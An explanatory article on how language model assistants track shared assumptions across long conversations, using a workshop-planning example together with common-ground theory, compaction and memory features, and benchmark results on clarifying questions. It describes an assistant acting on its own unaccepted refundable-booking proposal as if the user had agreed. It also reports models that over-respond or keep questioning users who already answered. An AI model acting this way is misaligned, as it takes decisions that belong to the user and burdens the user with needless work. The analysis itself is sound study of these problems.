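# How language model assistants track and revise shared assumptions in long conversations

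## What a shared assumption is and where an assistant keeps it

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers a person's messages in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks for them. In a long conversation, both sides leave most things unsaid because they rely on shared assumptions. A shared assumption is a statement that both sides are relying on, whether somebody said it, the assistant inferred it, or the assistant filled it in because nobody had mentioned the matter. For example, a user may name a city once, and every later message about rooms or trains depends on it. Such assumptions spare both sides from constantly repeating themselves, but either side can forget one, misremember who agreed to it, or keep using it after it stops being true.

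A few terms recur in research on the subject. A turn is one message from either side. A session is one conversation, which ends when the user leaves it and starts another. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of a word. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user, so researchers can run many conversations without recruiting people. A model judge is a language model that grades replies in place of a human grader.

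Two bodies of theory that predate language model assistants are relevant here. Philosophers and psychologists have studied common ground, which is what people in a conversation take each other to accept for the purposes of that conversation. Logicians have studied belief revision, the problem of what else to give up when new information conflicts with old.

### Ana's workshop

Suppose Ana spends three weeks planning a workshop with an assistant, over several sessions. She says it will be in person in Lisbon, for 20 people, and that she can spend at most 2,000 euros. She has found a room for 900 euros. She mentions that the workshop will last all day, so the assistant infers that everyone will need lunch and, because it has no price, assumes 30 euros each. Lunch then comes to 600 euros and the whole plan to 1,500, which leaves 500.

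Ana and the assistant settle on 12 May because the speaker's diary is clear that day and the room is free. While discussing the room, the assistant proposes that it should always book refundable rooms. Ana's next message is about the invitations, and she never responds to the proposal. In the third week she writes that the workshop will be online.

### Common ground, acceptance and belief

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of a woman who tells two friends that she is coming to town. If she emails them separately, each knows about the visit but not that the other knows. If she sends them one joint message, the visit becomes common ground, and either can mention it to the other without explanation.

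The best-known account of the difference comes from a philosopher of language, Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*. To presuppose something, on this account, is to take it for granted as background that the others take for granted too. A statement φ is common ground in a group when

1. every member accepts φ for the purpose of the conversation,
2. every member believes that every member accepts φ,
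3. every member believes that every member believes this,

and so on without end.

To accept a statement, in the sense used in the first line, is to treat it as true for some reason. Belief is the most common reason, but not the only one. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice points out a philosopher at a party as "the man drinking a martini". Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water, but the drink doesn't matter to their conversation, so he accepts the description and doesn't correct her. Ana could treat the lunch price in the same way. She might think 30 euros is a little low and still accept it for a first budget, without endorsing it as a forecast or agreeing to pay it.

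This account also explains how two people can presuppose different things without noticing. If φ is common ground, then it is common ground that φ is common ground. But when φ is not common ground, one party can still be sure that it is. Stalnaker calls a conversation defective when the parties presuppose different things. If the assistant carries on as though Ana had adopted the refundable-room rule, and Ana has forgotten that anyone suggested it, their conversation is defective. Neither will notice until a booking depends on the rule.

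An infinite series of beliefs about beliefs is a lot to expect even of people, and whether a language model has beliefs at all is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view on which common ground consists of commitments, meaning what each party may hold the other to. This view suits an assistant better because we can ask what Ana is entitled to expect of it without first settling what goes on inside it. On this view, a commitment requires some uptake from the other party. If Fred offers to mow the lawn and Wilma laughs off the offer, she cannot hold him to it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose work the entry draws on, adds that merely saying "I hear you" would not be enough either. The other party must accept, though not necessarily in words.

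This makes Ana's silence hard to interpret. People talking face to face often assume acceptance when nobody signals otherwise, but they can also see each other nod or frown. Typed conversation lacks most of those signals, and a user who doesn't respond to one sentence of a long reply may not have read it.

### Accommodation

Much enters common ground without anyone stating it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game, in which what counts as a correct move depends on the score. The score of a conversation includes what the parties presuppose, what they are planning and what one of them permits the other to do. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking does not create the fourth ball he needed. But when a remark in a conversation requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into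 existence at that moment, provided that nobody objects. Lewis calls this accommodation.

Lewis's example of planning is close to Ana's case. Two people are plotting a theft, and one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." No one had mentioned a car, but the plan now includes one unless the other plotter objects, perhaps by suggesting mopeds. The remark also requires a side gate. Lewis distinguishes the car, which the plotters plan for, from the gate, which they take to be there already. In the workshop, the refundable booking is part of the plan, and the speaker's free day is a presumed fact. Ana can decide to change the booking, but her decision can't change whether the speaker is free that day.

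Stalnaker considers why a listener should go along with a presupposition that nobody has argued for. In his example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob did not know that she had a sister.

1. Both of them know that Alice has said this.
2. Both know that people normally say "my sister" only when they take it as background that they have one. So both now believe that Alice takes her having a sister to be common ground.
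3. Bob supposes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he comes to believe it himself.
4. It follows from the second and third steps that her having a sister is common ground.

The third step matters most, and it depends on who is speaking and about what. If Ana writes "send everyone the video link", the assistant has good reason to accept that the workshop is now online, because that is her decision. If the assistant writes "with lunch at 30 euros, you have 500 left", Ana has no comparable reason to trust its price for lunch in Lisbon, but she may accept it anyway.

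Under Lewis's separate rule for permissions, the boundary of what is allowed moves to fit what a speaker says about it only if that speaker is in charge. A standing policy on bookings looks more like a permission than a fact, so by this rule Ana, but not the assistant, could bring the policy into force just by talking as if it held.

Relying on accommodation can also be rude, even when the listener is able to accommodate. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. The father, who didn't know she was engaged, would have liked to discuss the engagement. An assistant that writes "as usual, I chose the refundable rate" does the same on a smaller scale, because it puts something the user should decide where the user is least likely to question it. Sometimes the listener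 cannot accommodate. If Ana asks for "the other caterer" and has mentioned three, the assistant can tell that she has one in mind but not which. It needs to ask a clarifying question, one that settles which of several readings the user intends.

For both philosophers, a statement enters common ground unless somebody objects. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, reply that people also actively establish that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a process called grounding.

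### Four origins

An assistant's working assumptions differ in where they came from, and the origin decides how much weight each deserves.

| Origin | In the workshop | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the user | In person, Lisbon, 20 people, a limit of 2,000 euros | Ana's word |
| Inferred | Everyone will need lunch | Ana's remark that the workshop lasts all day |
| Default guess | Lunch costs 30 euros each | What such a lunch typically costs |
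| Proposed by the assistant | Always book refundable rooms | Nothing yet, since Ana has not replied |

An inference can be wrong, but it is based on a reason in the conversation, and the assistant should review it if that reason no longer holds. A default guess is a detail the assistant filled in because the user had not given it, without any such reason to support it. Unlike a default guess, a proposal is addressed to the user, who can refuse it.

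These origins are easy to lose track of. Once the 30 euros has appeared in four successive budgets, it looks just like the 900 euros for the room, since each is a number that both parties have seen many times. Whether the assistant can still tell them apart depends on what text is in its context.

### The context window

The context window is the text a model can read when producing its next reply. By default, nothing persists between replies, although developers often call the window the model's working memory. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application sends the earlier turns again with the new one. Developers can also have OpenAI store the earlier turns and send only an identifier for the previous response with the new turn, but the company still bills for all the earlier input tokens in the chain. The window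 has a fixed size in tokens and has to hold the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before replying.

The assistant's only record of "20 people" is a sentence in one of Ana's early messages, which the model rereads for every reply. The lunch price and the refundable-room proposal are in the assistant's own messages, and Ana followed the proposal with a message about invitations. A model normally has no separate list of what it and the user have agreed. In Lewis's terms, it has a record of the play but no scoreboard, so it must work out the score again each time. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues further that language models have no stable representation of common ground at all. He bases this claim on the general design of neural networks rather than on tests of long conversations.

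A developer can supply a scoreboard, such as a file of decisions that the application adds to every request, but somebody then has to decide what goes into it.

### Compaction

A conversation that covers three weeks of planning, with price lists and emails pasted in, may outgrow the context window. Compaction replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary so that it fits. As Anthropic's *Compaction* documented it in May 2026, the process started by default once the input passed 150,000 tokens. The model wrote a summary, and the system dropped everything before the summary from later requests.

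The model's default instruction was to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It didn't require the model to record who had proposed each item or whether the other side had agreed. A model might record that anyway, since the instruction was broad. But a natural way to shorten the assistant's proposal is "book refundable rooms," which turns an unanswered suggestion into a rule.

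Developers can reduce the risk. The newer version of compaction described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lets them keep recent turns word for word, and the overview recommends a custom instruction when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. Such an instruction helps a developer who already knows what later turns will need. OpenAI's compacted item is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so neither Ana nor the developer could check whether the lunch price was still marked as a guess.

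### The memory store

A memory store holds notes saved outside the context window, which the system retrieves in later turns or sessions. It lets Ana close the chat on Friday and continue the plan in a new chat on Monday. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's first saved memories were notes the model wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws memories from past chats without such a cue. Anthropic's Claude also saves notes on its own initiative, and it has a separate memory for each project.

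Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives an example much like Ana's. A user brainstorms a conference in chat, and when Claude later draws up the budget in another application, it already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. This saves the user a good deal of retyping, but it also means that a note such as "workshop in Lisbon, 20 people" carries over without the conversation that produced it or any doubts Ana expressed at the time.

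The same assumption can therefore exist in several places at once, worded differently in each. Some software deliberately links these copies. For example, the Inspect testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a setting that warns a model to save content to memory before compaction begins. The copies can also become inconsistent. When Ana corrects an assumption in today's chat, the text in the context window changes, but the saved note stays the same until something rewrites it.

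### What Ana's last message leaves open

When Ana writes that the workshop will be online, the assistant has to work out what else has changed. Her message and the three weeks before it raise these questions:

- Should the assistant have asked about the price of lunch before building a budget on its own guess? If Ana corrects the figure, will the old one stop affecting later replies?
- Did Ana's silence accept the refundable-room rule? If it did, does the rule cover this workshop only or every booking from now on?
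- After compaction, can the assistant still find what Ana said in the first week, and tell it from what it suggested itself?
- The room and the lunches seem to go. What about the 20 people and the limit of 2,000 euros, which she may have set with a room in mind?
- The date had two supports, and the free room no longer matters. Does 12 May stand on the speaker's diary alone?
- Was "in person" a mistake all along, or was it true until Ana changed her mind? Does the answer affect what the assistant should keep?
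- How plainly must Ana say it? Would a passing mention of a video link be enough to overturn three weeks of planning?
- If she asks in the autumn for "the same arrangements as last time", which arrangements will the memory store return?

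## How people establish and remember common ground

People look for positive evidence that a listener has understood them. Clark and Schaefer consider a lack of objection too weak a standard, because a listener who missed or misheard a remark won't object to it either. If one person says "She's leaving" and the other hears "She's sleeping", they now have different ideas of what they share, and their next remarks can increase the difference. Ana's going on to the invitations without objecting is therefore not enough to show that she accepted the refundable-room policy.

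### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer divide conversation into contributions, each of which requires both parties. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when they reach the grounding criterion, which is the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes."

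In this model, accepting a remark means taking it as understood, so a listener can accept a remark they think is false. Stalnaker used the word in a stronger sense, to mean treating a statement as true.

The evidence for the model comes from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of British conversations that researchers recorded without the speakers' knowledge. In one conversation, a man asks, "how much does Norman get off". The other speaker says "pardon", the man repeats himself, and the other speaker answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man had spoken the whole sentence the first time, but he had not yet succeeded in asking his question. The answer also lets him check which question the listener heard. If the answer had been "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have known that the listener had misunderstood him.

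Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood, roughly from weakest to strongest. Suppose the assistant tells Ana that the room is free on 12 May and that she can cancel the booking until April.

| Evidence | What the listener does | How Ana might give it |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps attending and shows no sign of trouble | She reads on, which the assistant can't observe |
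| Relevant next contribution | Starts on whatever naturally follows | "Then ask the speaker about that day." |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" | "OK" |
| Demonstration | Shows what she took the speaker to mean | "So we get our money back if we cancel in March." |
| Display | Repeats the words exactly | "12 May, can cancel until April." |

The strength of evidence principle is meant to prevent an endless series of acceptances, which might seem necessary because each acceptance is itself something said. If a remark needs evidence of a certain strength, people expect that evidence to need only weaker evidence in return. In one recording, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much". The repetition is strong evidence, the "yes" is weaker, and going on to the thanks is weaker still.

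Continuing the conversation is evidence of understanding only when the next remark is relevant. In another conversation, a speaker is describing a class of pupils when the listener asks about one boy, "what's his name then Charlie". The speaker continues, "and I've got several flower people", and the listener lets the question drop. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the listener tried to ask a question but failed to contribute. The assistant's proposal about refundable rooms looks much like that question.

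Turns in these recordings were also short, with a median of 13 words before the other speaker took over. When somebody spoke for 30 words or more, the listener put in a "yes" or an "m" after a median of nine words. At that pace, people can catch a misunderstanding before anything else depends on it. An assistant's reply may run to several hundred words and contain a price, two dates and a proposed policy, and Ana has no chance to respond after each one.

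### What typing changes

Asking for stronger evidence of understanding takes work. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) hold that people in a conversation try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers often produce imperfect sentences. For example, a speaker unsure of a name says "a man called Annegra?" with a rising tone, and his listener supplies "Allegra". Together they establish the name faster than he could have done by searching his memory.

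The purpose of a conversation affects how much effort is worth putting into establishing common ground. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number they were given word for word more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would have made the call useless. Ana's spending limit and the date deserve similar care, but the wording of a friendly greeting in the invitation probably doesn't.

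The medium also affects how much effort each kind of evidence takes. Face-to-face talk has six of the eight features that Clark and Brennan consider. The parties share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as the other produces them, can signal at the same moment, and keep their turns in order. Speech lacks the other two, the chance to review earlier messages and to revise a message before sending it. In a typed chat, Ana can do both, and the turns stay in order, but she can't nod halfway through the assistant's reply.

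In speech, a listener can say "uh huh" with almost no effort while the other person is still talking. In chat, it takes a separate message, and the reader has to work out which part of the previous message it refers to. Clark and Brennan observe that when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, people try to do more in each turn. That suits email, but a misunderstanding early in a long message can affect everything after it.

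Effort is also divided unevenly between an assistant and its user. The assistant can write 400 words in a few seconds, but Ana needs a minute or two to read them. Minimizing only the assistant's effort would not limit the length of its replies. Least collaborative effort also includes Ana's reading and the work of undoing a booking policy she never noticed.

### Tracking understanding turn by turn

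Traum (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, needed a version of the contribution model that a computer could use during a conversation. He was working on TRAINS, a system that planned rail freight with a user in ordinary language. With the original model, a system can often tell only in hindsight whether a presentation is complete. Suppose a user says, "Move the boxcar to Corning". The presentation is complete if the partner then says "ok", but this sentence is only part of it if the user goes on, "and load it with oranges". The system has to decide what to do next, though nothing in the first sentence shows which will happen.

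Traum also doubts that weaker and weaker evidence solves the problem of endless acceptances. The series has to stop somewhere, so some acceptance must need no evidence, and the principle doesn't identify which one. Clark and Brennan's answer is that continued attention and a relevant next turn are not separate presentations, so nobody has to accept them. Traum's own model simply doesn't require an acknowledgement to be acknowledged.

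Relevance is harder to interpret, because someone who moves on may be showing "mere obliviousness", as Traum puts it in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*. He proposes a test for three successive messages, the first and third from one party and the second from the other. The third message is strong evidence that its sender understood the second if it makes sense only because of the second, and weak evidence at best if it would have made just as much sense without it. "Only Friday and Monday" passes easily, since nobody would say it unprompted. Ana's message about the invitations fails, because she could have written the same thing if the assistant had never mentioned refundable rooms.

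Traum replaces the two phases with seven grounding acts, each small enough to fit in a single utterance:

- **Initiate:** open a new unit of content.
- **Continue:** add related content to one's own open unit.
- **Acknowledge:** claim or show understanding of what the other party said.
- **Repair:** correct the content, or supply something missing from it.
- **Request repair:** signal a failure to understand.
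- **Request acknowledgement:** ask the other party to confirm understanding.
- **Cancel:** abandon the unit.

Each unit is in one of seven states at any time. In the table below, the initiator is whoever opened the unit, and the responder is the other party.

| State | Where the unit stands | What normally happens next |
|---|---|---|
| S | Nobody has opened it | The initiator opens it, which leads to 1 |
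| 1 | The initiator has presented something | The responder acknowledges it, which leads to F |
| 2 | The responder has requested a repair | The initiator makes the repair, which leads back to 1 |
| 3 | The responder has made a repair | The initiator acknowledges the repair, which leads to F |
| 4 | The initiator has requested a repair | The responder makes the repair, which leads to 3 |
| F | The parties have grounded it | They go on to another unit |
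| D | It is dead, and nobody can ground it | Somebody has to raise the content again in a new unit |

In a planning conversation from the thesis, a manager says that they should move "the engine at Avon, engine E, to", and the partner interrupts with "engine E1". The manager's words put the unit in state 1, and the partner's correction moves it to state 3. The manager then says "E1", which acknowledges the correction and moves the unit to state F. The partner adds "okay", and the unit stays in state F. Traum admits that his model permits this last "okay" without explaining why anyone would say it.

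A unit that has reached state F can still be reopened. It returns to state 1 if the initiator repairs it and goes to state 3 if the responder does. A request for repair also reopens it. Traum describes F as a current "best guess" about what the parties have grounded. Suppose Ana and the assistant have settled on 12 May, and a day later she asks, "You did mean the Tuesday?" Her question reopens the unit, though both had thought it finished. In the model, a unit can be reopened only until the parties have opened a certain number of later units.

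### Ana's silence in the model

The assistant's proposal to book refundable rooms opens a unit in state 1, which means it needs Ana's acknowledgement. By the relevance test, her next message doesn't acknowledge the proposal, so the unit stays in state 1 while the conversation moves on. TRAINS kept a limited stack of recent units and treated an unfinished unit that dropped off the end as cancelled, or state D. After three weeks of messages, the proposal would be in state D. The assistant could still suggest it again, but shouldn't act as though Ana had adopted it.

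Models of spoken conversation should be applied to chat with some caution. Traum reports that more than 93% of substantive turns in the spoken TRAINS dialogues drew some grounding response. When people solved a mystery in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard, only 41% of their messages did. He attributes much of the gap to the effort grounding takes in each medium and to the fact that writing on a whiteboard stays in view. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of typing, but it does suggest that it is normal for a written message to go unacknowledged. Ana may well have read and understood the proposal, but the assistant has no evidence either way.

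It could have obtained some by requesting an acknowledgement with the question "Should I always book refundable rooms?" In the model, that question leaves the unit in state 1 but obliges Ana to respond.

If Ana had replied more vaguely, "Great, thanks. Now the invitations," it would have been harder to tell whether she was acknowledging the assistant's whole message or only the good news about the room. In Traum's basic model, an acknowledgement grounds an entire unit, though he recognises that people often acknowledge only part of one. In a TRAINS dialogue, one speaker asks "which route do you wanna take", and the other replies "took to Avon". The reply shows that the second speaker understood that they were choosing a route, but not where it was supposed to end. Traum suggests splitting such a unit in two, with one part in state F and the other in state 2. An assistant could put a standing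 policy in its own unit, so that general thanks for the room don't appear to acknowledge the policy too.

### Understanding a proposal and agreeing to it

Even a clear acknowledgement wouldn't have committed Ana to the policy. Traum uses "acknowledge" for understanding and reserves "accept" for agreement with a proposed plan. TRAINS tracked this difference by moving each proposal through a series of records. The first record held proposals the system had decided to make but had not yet mentioned. Once the system stated a proposal, it moved to a record of proposals the user might not have understood. After an acknowledgement, it moved to a record of proposals that both parties could assume the system had made. Its content entered their shared plan only if the user accepted it.

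Ana's possible replies come apart in the same way.

| What Ana does | State of the unit | Has she agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes only about the invitations | 1, and eventually D | No |
| Asks, "Do you mean free cancellation?" | 2 | No |
| Writes, "I see, but take the cheaper rate" | F | No, she has refused |
| Writes, "Yes, for this workshop" | F | Yes, within limits |
| Writes, "Yes, always do that" | F | Yes |

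The last three replies all ground the proposal, but the assistant should act differently after each. It therefore needs to track the proposal's grounding status (whether Ana accepted, ignored or revised it, or accepted it only within limits) as well as whether she understood it. Limited acceptance, such as "Yes, for this workshop", is probably the easiest status to lose, because dropping three words from a note leaves only "Yes".

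Traum also distinguishes a repair from a change to content that the parties have already grounded. Ana's message that the workshop will be online is a change, because she had meant "in person" and the assistant had understood her. Her message opens a new unit, which the assistant can ground by replying "online, then". But it still has to work out what to do about the room, the lunches and the date.

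### What people remember

The contribution model describes what people do when they talk, but it doesn't imply that they store a list of everything they have grounded and consult it before each remark. Experiments on whether they do have given mixed results.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, sat eight pairs of students on either side of a screen. Each student had the same 12 cards, showing abstract figures made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and misplaced only 2% of the cards.

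On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front." By the fourth it was "the ice skater". This was typical:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Placements where the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

Practice could explain some of the shortening, since people get quicker at describing a picture by the sixth time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think agreement between the partners also mattered, partly because Krauss and Weinheimer had found, in an earlier version of the task, that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

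The other reason is how the length of descriptions changed within each trial. As the pair placed more cards, fewer remained to confuse with the next one, so the director could say less. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each card. If directors were only giving enough information to pick out one card from those left, descriptions should have shrunk just as much on the last trial, when the cards ran out at the same rate. Instead, they shrank by 0.4 words per card. By then, both partners had accepted a name for each figure, and "the ice skater" worked about as well with 11 other cards on the table as with one.

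When people settle on a name for something in conversation, it's less clear whether they remember it as agreed with a particular partner or just as a name that worked. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, argue that they remember it as agreed with that partner. They call this kind of temporary agreement about how to describe a thing a conceptual pact. People in separate conversations chose the same term for the same everyday object only 10% of the time, but within a conversation they tended to settle on one term, and they often kept it when a simpler one would have done. For example, a speaker who had said "loafer" to pick out one shoe among several might go on saying "loafer" when only one shoe was left.

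*When conceptual pacts are broken* describes a more direct test. A listener first settled on a term for an object with one speaker. Then either that speaker or a new one referred to the object, using the old term or an unfamiliar one. Listeners took longer to find the object when the original speaker used the unfamiliar term than when the new speaker did. It made little difference who used the old term. So people seem to connect a term with the person they agreed on it with, but they notice mainly when that person departs from it.

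Other experiments show people ignoring what they know about their partner. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, placed a grid of 16 slots between a participant and a director, who was secretly working for the researchers. The participant could see every object, but a few slots had closed backs so the director couldn't see inside. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles and the director saw only the larger two. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only have meant the smaller of the two he could see. A device tracked the participant's eyes.

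Participants looked at the hidden object more often when it fitted the director's words than when the researchers had replaced it with something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. They also settled on the right object about 1.4 seconds later on average. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of trials, and in most of those they picked it up and moved it. None of the 20 participants reached for the unrelated object.

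The earlier participants might have lost track of which slots the director couldn't see, so Keysar and colleagues had 40 new participants hide the objects themselves before each round. These participants still reached for a hidden object in 20% of trials. The researchers conclude that people sometimes interpret a remark from their own point of view first, then use common ground to correct the mistake.

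This was a hard test because the hidden candle was the smallest of the three, so it fitted "the small candle" better than the one the director meant. Participants also avoided reaching for the wrong object in more than three-quarters of trials. Psychologists still disagree about how early common ground affects interpretation, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely check what they share before deciding what a speaker means.

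Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *The Impact of Memory Demands on Audience Design During Language Production*, propose that people mostly rely on ordinary memory, which fits both sets of results. On this view, seeing or hearing a partner brings back things associated with that partner, and things that come to mind easily feel shared. Speakers should therefore tailor what they say better when the associations are simple. In the experiment, directors described picture cards to two matchers, who had dealt with either separate or overlapping categories of picture. Directors tailored their descriptions to the matcher more when the categories had been separate. A dedicated record of who knew what should have worked in both cases, but memory has more trouble when both partners are associated with the same kind of picture.

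### A standard for machines

People don't achieve perfect mutual belief with each other, so it would be unreasonable to expect an assistant to achieve it with its user. People get by with fallible memory and quick repair, and much of their protection from mistakes comes from the setting. When a participant reaches for the wrong candle, the director is a few feet away and can say "no, the other one", so they lose only a second or two. An assistant, however, may send a booking to a hotel before Ana sees what it has assumed. If it can't rely on her to catch the error in time, it has to do more of the checking itself before it acts.

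When an action depends on a statement, the assistant should therefore be able to tell who introduced the statement, whether the other side showed any understanding of it, and whether they agreed to it and with what limits. It needn't do this for every remark, because the grounding criterion requires only enough understanding for the current purpose, and Ana would soon tire of an assistant that confirmed each sentence.

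Traum suggests a rough way to judge when another check is worth making. Let μ be the content in question and α something the assistant could do to help ground it, such as asking Ana a question. The usefulness of α is then approximately

U(α, μ) ≈ GC(μ) × [G(μ, α) − G(μ)] / C(α)

where GC(μ) is how important it is to ground the content, G(μ) is how well the parties have grounded it already, G(μ, α) is how well they would have grounded it after the act, and C(α) is what the act costs both of them. Traum calls this an initial attempt, and he provides no scale for measuring any of the quantities. Still, it separates Ana's cases sensibly. The refundable-room policy would apply to every future booking, nobody has grounded it, and a one-line question would settle it. The spending limit is important too, but Ana stated it herself and the assistant has used it in several budgets without objection,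 so asking again would gain little.

Traum leaves open whether a computer system needs an explicit model of grounding or could be designed to behave properly without one. A language model that rereads the conversation before each reply is an example of the second approach. Horton and Gerrig's account gives this approach some support, because people also seem to manage without a separate record of common ground most of the time. But when people remember a proposal, they often also remember who made it, and a summary of the conversation may leave that out.

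## When assistants check understanding and when asking pays

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that language model assistants seldom asked users what they meant and often wrote more than users had asked for. The paper compares WildChat and Bing Chat, two collections of people's conversations with OpenAI models, with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant.

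### What assistants do in recorded conversations

Shaikh and colleagues labelled each turn by what it did for mutual understanding. In a clarification, one party asks what the other meant or clears up a possible misunderstanding. In a follow-up, one party asks for more about something already understood. A user who writes "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" is making a repair, and one who rewords an earlier request is making a reformulation. An over-response gives the user more than they reasonably asked for.

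The language model GPT-4o-mini did the labelling. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 10 conversations from each collection by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After discussing the cases and labelling again, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels then scored 0.75 out of 1 against theirs. The labels are good enough to show large differences, but a gap of one or two percentage points could be due to labelling errors.

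| Share of turns | With a model as assistant | With a person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifications by the user | 6% | 3% |
| Clarifications by the assistant | 2% | 2% |
| Over-responses by the assistant | 45% | 5% |
| Repairs and reformulations by the user | 23% | 7% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models clarify a third as often as people. But that ratio compares the models with their own users, and the people who played assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The tasks also differed between collections, so the low rate doesn't by itself show that the models asked too little. The other rows are stronger evidence of a problem. Users of the model assistants had to correct or reword things about three times as often, and they received far more text they hadn't asked for.

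An assistant can over-respond instead of asking a question. If Ana writes "help me with the invitation", the assistant can ask whether she wants a draft or advice, or it can supply a plan, a draft and some tips in the hope that one of them is right. Over-responding saves her from answering a question, but she has to read everything. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar habit in a game where two partners work out which pictures they have in common. Pairs of people used 338 words over 74 turns on average. Pairs of GPT-4.1 models used 800 words over 15 turns and scored lower, 15.0 out of 18 against 16.6.

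Signs of failed understanding also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first turn was a repair or another such sign was 0.12. After one such turn, the chance that the next turn was also one rose to 0.30. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 0.08 to 0.32. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a difficult or badly worded request would produce the same pattern without any such effect. Some users gave up and started again. In 10.7% of WildChat sessions, the user repaired or reworded a request they had made in another session within the previous half hour.

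These logs come from older models. Newer counts exist for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. Two 2026 papers, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues) and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues), describe experiments that removed information from tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The same three models appear in both experiments.

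| Share of attempts with at least one question | Pu and colleagues | Gulati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

Ranked by how often they ask, the models come in the same order in both experiments, so some models do ask more than others. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more than three times as often in one experiment as in the other. The tasks and set-up evidently matter a great deal, so a single figure for how often models ask would mean little.

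### Tests of whether a model asks when it should

Asking few questions is a fault only if more were needed. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 tasks, to test whether they were. They reasoned that some requests are so vague that any reply will lead to trouble, so they trained a small model to predict a user's next move from the user's message alone. They then chose opening messages from WildChat for which the model's prediction was both confident and correct.

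The assistant scores a point for asking a clarifying question if the user was likely to run into difficulty, for asking a follow-up question if the user was likely to want to develop the answer, and for doing neither if the request was clear. The models averaged 23%, worse than the 33% they would have got by choosing at random. They were right on 96% of the clear requests and 2% of the others, so they nearly always answered without asking a question.

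The score is meaningful only if you accept the benchmark's idea of a good reply. For example, the benchmark treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, so a list of common causes would earn no points, even though it would help many people who ask. The predictor was also weak, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, although choosing only its correct predictions removed many of its errors. When the researchers used a similar predictor to tell a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when to ask, the model's score rose to 54%. Part of that rise probably reflects agreement between two predictors built in the same way.

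Knowing when to stop asking is a separate skill. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short dialogues. Each begins with an ambiguous request and a clarifying question, which a simulated user answers in one of six ways. The assistant should go ahead with the task if the user answers precisely or refuses to say more, and ask again if the answer is vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

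| Correct decisions | After a vague answer | After a precise answer | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 37% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 97% | 73% |

Luo and colleagues report a consistent bias towards asking too little. That fits Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of these models, but Claude and Gemini mostly asked too much, and kept questioning users who had already answered fully or declined to answer.

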